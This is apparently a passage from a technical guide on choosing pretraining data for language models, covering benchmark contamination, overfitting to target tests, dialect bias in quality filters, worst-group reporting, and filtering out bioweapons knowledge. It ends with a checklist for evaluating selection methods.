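Selecting data for its similarity to a target set increases the risk of contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. If the target set resembles the test, the highest-scoring web pages may include copies of the test questions. A random sample would contain far fewer copies, so contamination favours the selected subset when the two are compared.

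To keep benchmark questions out of the data for MobileLLM-R2, Zhao and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words or word-pieces with any benchmark question. This removed 2.3 million documents, which contained 0.4% of the pool's tokens. They also made sure that the target set shared no questions with the tests.

Checking for shared runs of 13 words finds only nearly exact copies. A 20-word question contains eight such runs, and all eight include the tenth word, so replacing that word would hide the copy. Comparing embeddings could find some reworded questions. A test written after the data was collected avoids the problem.

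A method that selects data to suit a particular benchmark can do well on that benchmark and badly on others, even if the training data contains no copied test questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports separate scores for tests inside and outside the target, using 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on text from DCLM.

| Selection | Tests in the target | Other tests | Overall |
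|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.2 | 45.8 | 55.6 |
| DSIR | 61.7 | 41.8 | 54.5 |
| UCE filter | 64.5 | 46.8 | 58.1 |

DSIR, which samples documents to match the words of the target, raised scores by half a point on the targeted tests and lowered them by four points on the others. The other filter improved both, so a gain on the target doesn't have to weaken other abilities. A developer can only find out whether it did by running both kinds of test.

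### Whose writing the filter removes

A quality filter can also remove the writing of particular groups of people, and standard benchmarks rarely show it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence of this. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

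Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as literary prizes or ratings of news sources for factual accuracy.

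Modern filters use different positive examples, but later work found a similar problem with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. They also estimated African American Language's share of the documents in several data sets.

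| Data set | Share in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 show the effect of a single filter, a list of banned words. By these counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. The share of documents in African American Language is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb.

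The shares are rough because the program that identified the language was trained on tweets. Native speakers who checked a sample of the texts it picked from C4 often found no features of African American Language in them. They judged that about half of the texts in filtered C4 that did have such features were probably not written by native speakers. They also judged that about a quarter of the sample reinforced stereotypes. Loosening the filter alone would therefore bring back poor examples along with good ones. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully and involving speakers of the language.

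Developers can run a similar check for other groups. *AboutMe* (2024) examines ten quality and language filters using people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites. Developers can compare how many pages a filter removes for different places or occupations without training a model. To see how the filter affects a trained model, they can test the model on knowledge that the filter may have left out. For example, Sabolčec and colleagues found a weakness in their English-only filter by using questions about everyday culture.

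### The worst group's score

An average score can rise while one group's results get much worse. Suppose a model trained on all the data answers 90% of questions correctly, both on common subjects and on a rare one that makes up a tenth of the test. If a model trained on a subset gets 93% on the common subjects and 70% on the rare one, its average is higher, at 90.7%. Reporting the lowest group score would reveal the loss.

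In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing ways of pruning image data can produce strongly biased classifiers. Their method sets how much data to keep from each class, then chooses examples at random within the class. This improved accuracy on the worst class but modestly lowered average accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) studied data with misleading patterns, such as birds that usually appear against a particular background. Some methods that favoured difficult examples chose a subset in which these patterns were weaker, but this did not reliably make the trained model more accurate on the worst group. Developers therefore need to test the model as well as inspect the data.

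Both studies used classifiers with clearly defined groups. A language model has no fixed list of groups, so the developer has to decide before looking at the results which dialects, regions and subjects to measure.

### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Sometimes the developer wants the model to lose an ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about that subject, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

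The usual alternative to filtering the training data is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download the model can undo this with a little fine-tuning. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so filtering doesn't prevent misuse of a model that can search the web.

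Checking this kind of selection requires two sets of tests. Scores on the dangerous subject should fall, and should stay low even if someone tries to retrain the model. Scores on related subjects, such as medicine and ordinary biology, should not drop. A larger model might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, so developers should repeat the tests at the size they intend to release.

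### A checklist

1. Add up all the computing spent on selection, including rejected methods, and divide it by the number of runs that will use the result.
2. Train on a random subset that uses the same total computing, drawn from the same deduplicated pool. Also try all the data for fewer passes and a very cheap method such as BM25.
3. Tune the learning rate for each data set, or use a very low one for the small runs.
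4. Use at least three seeds and two model sizes.
5. Use different questions for selecting data, adjusting the method and final testing. Remove copies of the test questions, and include tests outside the target.
6. Compare what the filter removes by dialect, region and subject, read a sample of it, and report the worst group's score as well as the average.
7. Keep the rejected documents and their scores, so that a later team can reverse the decision.
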